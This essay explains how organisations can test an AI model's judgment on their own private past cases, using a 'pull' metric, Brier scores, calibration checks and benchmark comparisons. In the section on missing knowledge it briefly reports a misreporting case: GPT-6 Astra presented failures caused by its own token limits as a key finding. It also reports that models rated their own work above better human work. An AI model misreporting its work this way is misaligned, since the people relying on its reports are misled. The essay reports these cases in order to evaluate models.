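The best way to test a model's judgment is on an organisation's own records of past cases. The cases should have ended after the model's training cut-off, to avoid look-ahead bias, and their outcomes should never have been public. The second condition matters because stated cut-offs aren't exact, and a press release or lawsuit can reveal how a private project turned out.

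1. Take every case from a given period, or a random sample. People who choose cases from memory tend to choose the dramatic ones.
2. For each case, collect only what the organisation knew on the day it made the decision. Project folders often contain later emails that reveal the result.
3. Fix the wording of the question and the method of scoring before running the test.
4. Ask about each case several times, in a new conversation each time, with the model's memory of earlier chats switched off.
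5. If the answers need grading, give them to someone who doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote them.

Mathematicians run a similar public test. For First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), they submitted research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. The editors chose ten and gave five AI systems one attempt each at every problem. About 30 expert referees then reviewed the solutions double blind and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A company would do well to judge correctness separately from presentation too, because a fluent report can make a bad recommendation look sound.

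Test cases lose their value once a model may have trained on them. First Proof planned to publish its problems and solutions with the results, so each batch can serve as a test only once. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models plan AI experiments, keeps its tasks secret for this reason. Before uploading its records, a company should check whether its contract allows the developer to train on them.

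### Measuring the pull towards published figures

The records can show whether a model's estimate is closer to the organisation's own experience or to the published figure:

pull = (model's estimate − private rate) / (published rate − private rate)

A pull of 0 means the model's estimate matches the private records, and a pull of 1 means it matches the published figure.

Here is an invented example. Published case studies report that 80% of new stock-control systems were working within a year. A company that has installed 40 of them finds that 22 were, which is 55%. The model estimates 74%. The pull is

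(74 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 0.76

so the estimate is about three-quarters of the way from the company's own rate to the published one.

Forty projects are too few to measure this precisely. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. The company's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere within two standard errors of 55%, and each possible rate gives a different pull.

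| Number of records | Success rate | Standard error | Plausible true rate | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 8 points | 40% to 70% | 0.85 to 0.40 |
| 400 | 55% | 2.5 points | 50% to 60% | 0.80 to 0.70 |

With 40 records, the company can conclude that the model leans towards the published figure, but not by how much. When the private and published rates are close, the estimate of the pull is even less certain, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

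A high pull doesn't prove that the model took its estimate from the case studies. The published figure could also be accurate for companies in general, while this company takes on harder projects or manages them badly. Either way, 74% is too high for this company.

### What to do about a high pull

For another stock-control system, the company can simply use its own 55%. The pull is more useful for a similar question on which it has no records. Rearranging the formula gives

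corrected estimate = (model's estimate − pull × published rate) / (1 − pull)

Suppose the company is considering warehouse robots for the first time, the published success rate is 70%, and the model estimates 66%. With a pull of 0.76, the corrected estimate is 53%. But the pull was measured from 40 records and could be anything from 0.40 to 0.85, which gives corrected estimates from 63% down to 43%. With 400 records, the range would be 57% to 50%. The correction is also valid only if the pull is the same for robots as for stock control, which would be more plausible if the company found a similar pull across several kinds of project.

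Correction works badly when the pull is high. Dividing by 0.24 turns a one-point change in the model's answer into a change of about four points in the corrected estimate, so rewording the question slightly could change the result a great deal.

A better remedy is often to give the model the records and measure the pull again. The company should hold some cases back for the second test, because a model that has read the outcomes can repeat them. If the company supplies 20 of its 40 cases, the standard error on the other 20 is about 11 percentage points, so a small company can detect only a large improvement.

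The pull doesn't have to fall to zero, because a company with only a few cases of its own may be right to give the published rate some weight. If it treats the published 80% as worth 20 extra cases, it gets 16 successes from those and 22 from its own 40, which is 38 out of 60, or 63%. That estimate has a pull of 0.33.

If the company has no records to supply, or the pull stays high when it supplies them, it can still use the model for steps that someone can check. For example, the model could compare the supplier's contract with the project plan and list the contradictions, while a person who knows the company's past projects estimates the chance of finishing on time.

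### Telling one case from another

An accurate overall rate doesn't help a manager decide which of ten projects to worry about. To test that, the company can ask the model for the probability of success in each of the 40 past cases and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. The table shows the score the company would get by giving every project the same probability.

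| Probability given to every project | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 74% | 0.284 |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 55% | 0.248 |

Always answering 74% scores worse than always answering 50%. To be useful on individual projects, the model has to score better than 0.248, which it can do only by using information about each project.

A model can also rank cases well while rating all of them too highly, as GPT-4 did when it predicted the effects of survey experiments. Suppose 14 of the 20 projects the model rated highest succeeded, compared with 8 of the 20 it rated lowest. The company could then keep the model's ranking but lower its probabilities. But the difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 15, so the company would want more cases before relying on the ranking.

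The company can use the same records to check the model's stated confidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. If only 12 of 20 such events happened in the test, the company should treat the model's "90%" as closer to 60%. Calibration on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones, since the small models that diagnosed common diseases fairly well were far too confident about rare ones.

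### The wording of the question

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Wording can matter as much, as it did in the leading questions about medical claims.

Some simple habits reduce these effects:

- Ask whether something is true before asking why it is true.
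- Leave out which answer you are hoping for.
- Give the options in both orders and average the results.
- Ask separately for the probabilities of success and failure, and check that they add up to about 100%.

When the material is a persuasive report, the prompts that reduced the effect of spin in medical abstracts are also worth trying. A company should keep using whatever wording it tested, because its measurement of how far the material sways the model applies only to that wording.

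If a model's answers vary widely across different versions of a question, it has no settled estimate. Consistent answers may still be wrong, because a skew in the training text can affect every version.

### When several models agree

When three models agree on the answer to an important question, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

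Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right more than 98% of the time.

Suppose three models are each right on 80% of questions, but the published record is misleading on 15% of questions and all three follow it. Their errors on the remaining questions are independent. All three will be right on about 71% of questions and wrong on about 15%, so an answer they agree on will be correct only about 83% of the time, barely better than one model's answer. A majority vote among a hundred such models would still be wrong on every question where the record is misleading.

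Models from different developers probably share many errors. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that are rare in one corpus are usually rare in others, and the models were trained on many of the same overstated results.

Disagreement between models can be more informative than agreement. ChatGPT and DeepSeek made different forecasts for Chinese companies, and the difference led researchers to the missing news. A better way to confirm an answer is to use a source that doesn't depend on the text the models learned from, such as a regulator's file, a measurement or someone who has done the job.

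### How current models compare with professionals

Recent tests give very different impressions of how good models are at professional tasks. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The table also includes results from Baig and colleagues and from Sherburn.

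| Task | Standard for a good answer | Leading models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting public events | What happened | A team of the ten best bots was 0.26 points per question behind | A team of ten professionals |
| Epoch AI's own work | What Epoch expects of employees | Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of requirements, GPT-6.2 Astra 65% | Acceptable work meets 100% |
| Choosing between research proposals | Experienced researchers' preferences | Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time | Other researchers agreed 77% of the time |
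| Planning experiments on a given problem | Reaching a given score with less computing | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient | The best expert attempt at each task |

The forecasting gap between the bots and the professionals is small enough to be chance, whereas the bots were 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 was 12 points behind, presumably because most were worse than the top ten.

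This result is good evidence about questions with plenty of public information. A typical question in the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Professionals and bots can read the same news about deliveries, so neither group has much private knowledge.

Some forecasting tests also give the forecaster a market price, which already combines many people's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that a model anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the news doesn't justify the move. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome.

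*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives a reason for caution that applies to people as well as models. On ForecastBench's market questions, 442 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been given. None reliably beat it, although the superforecasters' median came close, so a forecaster can score well by copying the price. Copying is sensible when there is a price, but a company that wants to know whether its supplier will deliver on time doesn't have one.

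Epoch's test comes closer to measuring what an employer needs to know. No model met Epoch's standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index would not have predicted the 17-point difference between them. The models also ranked their own work above better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

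The failure on every task partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the group removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always make models look far from ready.

Almost every model that Baig and colleagues tested scored close to chance on research proposals, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way.

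### How much of the shortfall is missing knowledge?

If missing knowledge causes a shortfall, supplying it should help. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A model that capable has surely read that a low token limit cuts answers off, so it seems to have failed to check its own work.

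Most models did better when Baig and colleagues included the researchers' scoring guide in the prompt. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, rather than what makes a proposal good.

Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by the wrong standard. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the scoring guide told both people and models not to focus on how well it answered that question. The models did anyway. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Guessing would get about half of those right, so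 ignorance alone is a poor explanation for the low score. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

The way Baig and colleagues built the test may also have lowered the models' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped select the best ones, which probably removed many weak proposals that a model could recognise and left the choices where models' judgment was least useful.

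Missing knowledge could still explain part of the gap. An experienced researcher has seen ideas fail that nobody wrote up, while a model has mostly read about ideas that became papers. When the researchers in TASTE disagreed, it was most often because they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. Such expectations may come from unpublished experience, but nobody has tested whether giving a model a list of abandoned projects would improve its choices.

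Feedback seems to matter a great deal. In Sherburn's test, the model receives a fixed problem, designs an experiment, sees the result and designs the next one, while a separate program writes the code. On average across the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best of at least two experts on each, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The test had only eight tasks, and the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. But the result suggests that a model with the usual gaps in its training text can still plan research well if it finds out quickly what works.

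Choosing which problem to study is harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in published work by a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals from research available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. This test measures how well models predict what researchers will do, which may differ from what researchers should do.

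An organisation can investigate its own case by running the model on the same set of past decisions three times. In the first run, the model gets only the question. In the second, it also gets the relevant records, and in the third, it gets the records and a hint about what to consider. If the answers improve a lot with the records, the model lacked facts. If they improve only with the hint, it had the facts but didn't identify which ones mattered, as happened in LabBench. Errors that remain after both probably have another cause, such as careless work or a different standard for a good answer.

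### Experts' experience is selective too

The alternative to a model's judgment is usually a person's, and people also learn from a skewed sample. A surgeon may never hear about a patient who took a complication to another hospital. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. The chemists who ran nearly all their experiments at pH 8 had no way of knowing how well other values worked.

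Experts also disagree more than their confidence suggests. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept just the judgments that people felt strongly about. The 77% in the table comes from narrowing these further to pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to give a considered opinion.

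A company should therefore test its experts in the same way as the model. In the invented example, it could ask its project managers to estimate the success rate of stock-control systems before they look at the records. If they answer 65%, their pull towards the published figure is 0.40, compared with the model's 0.76. They can also give a probability for each past project, which the company can score alongside the model's. These should be projects the managers didn't work on, because they would remember how their own turned out.
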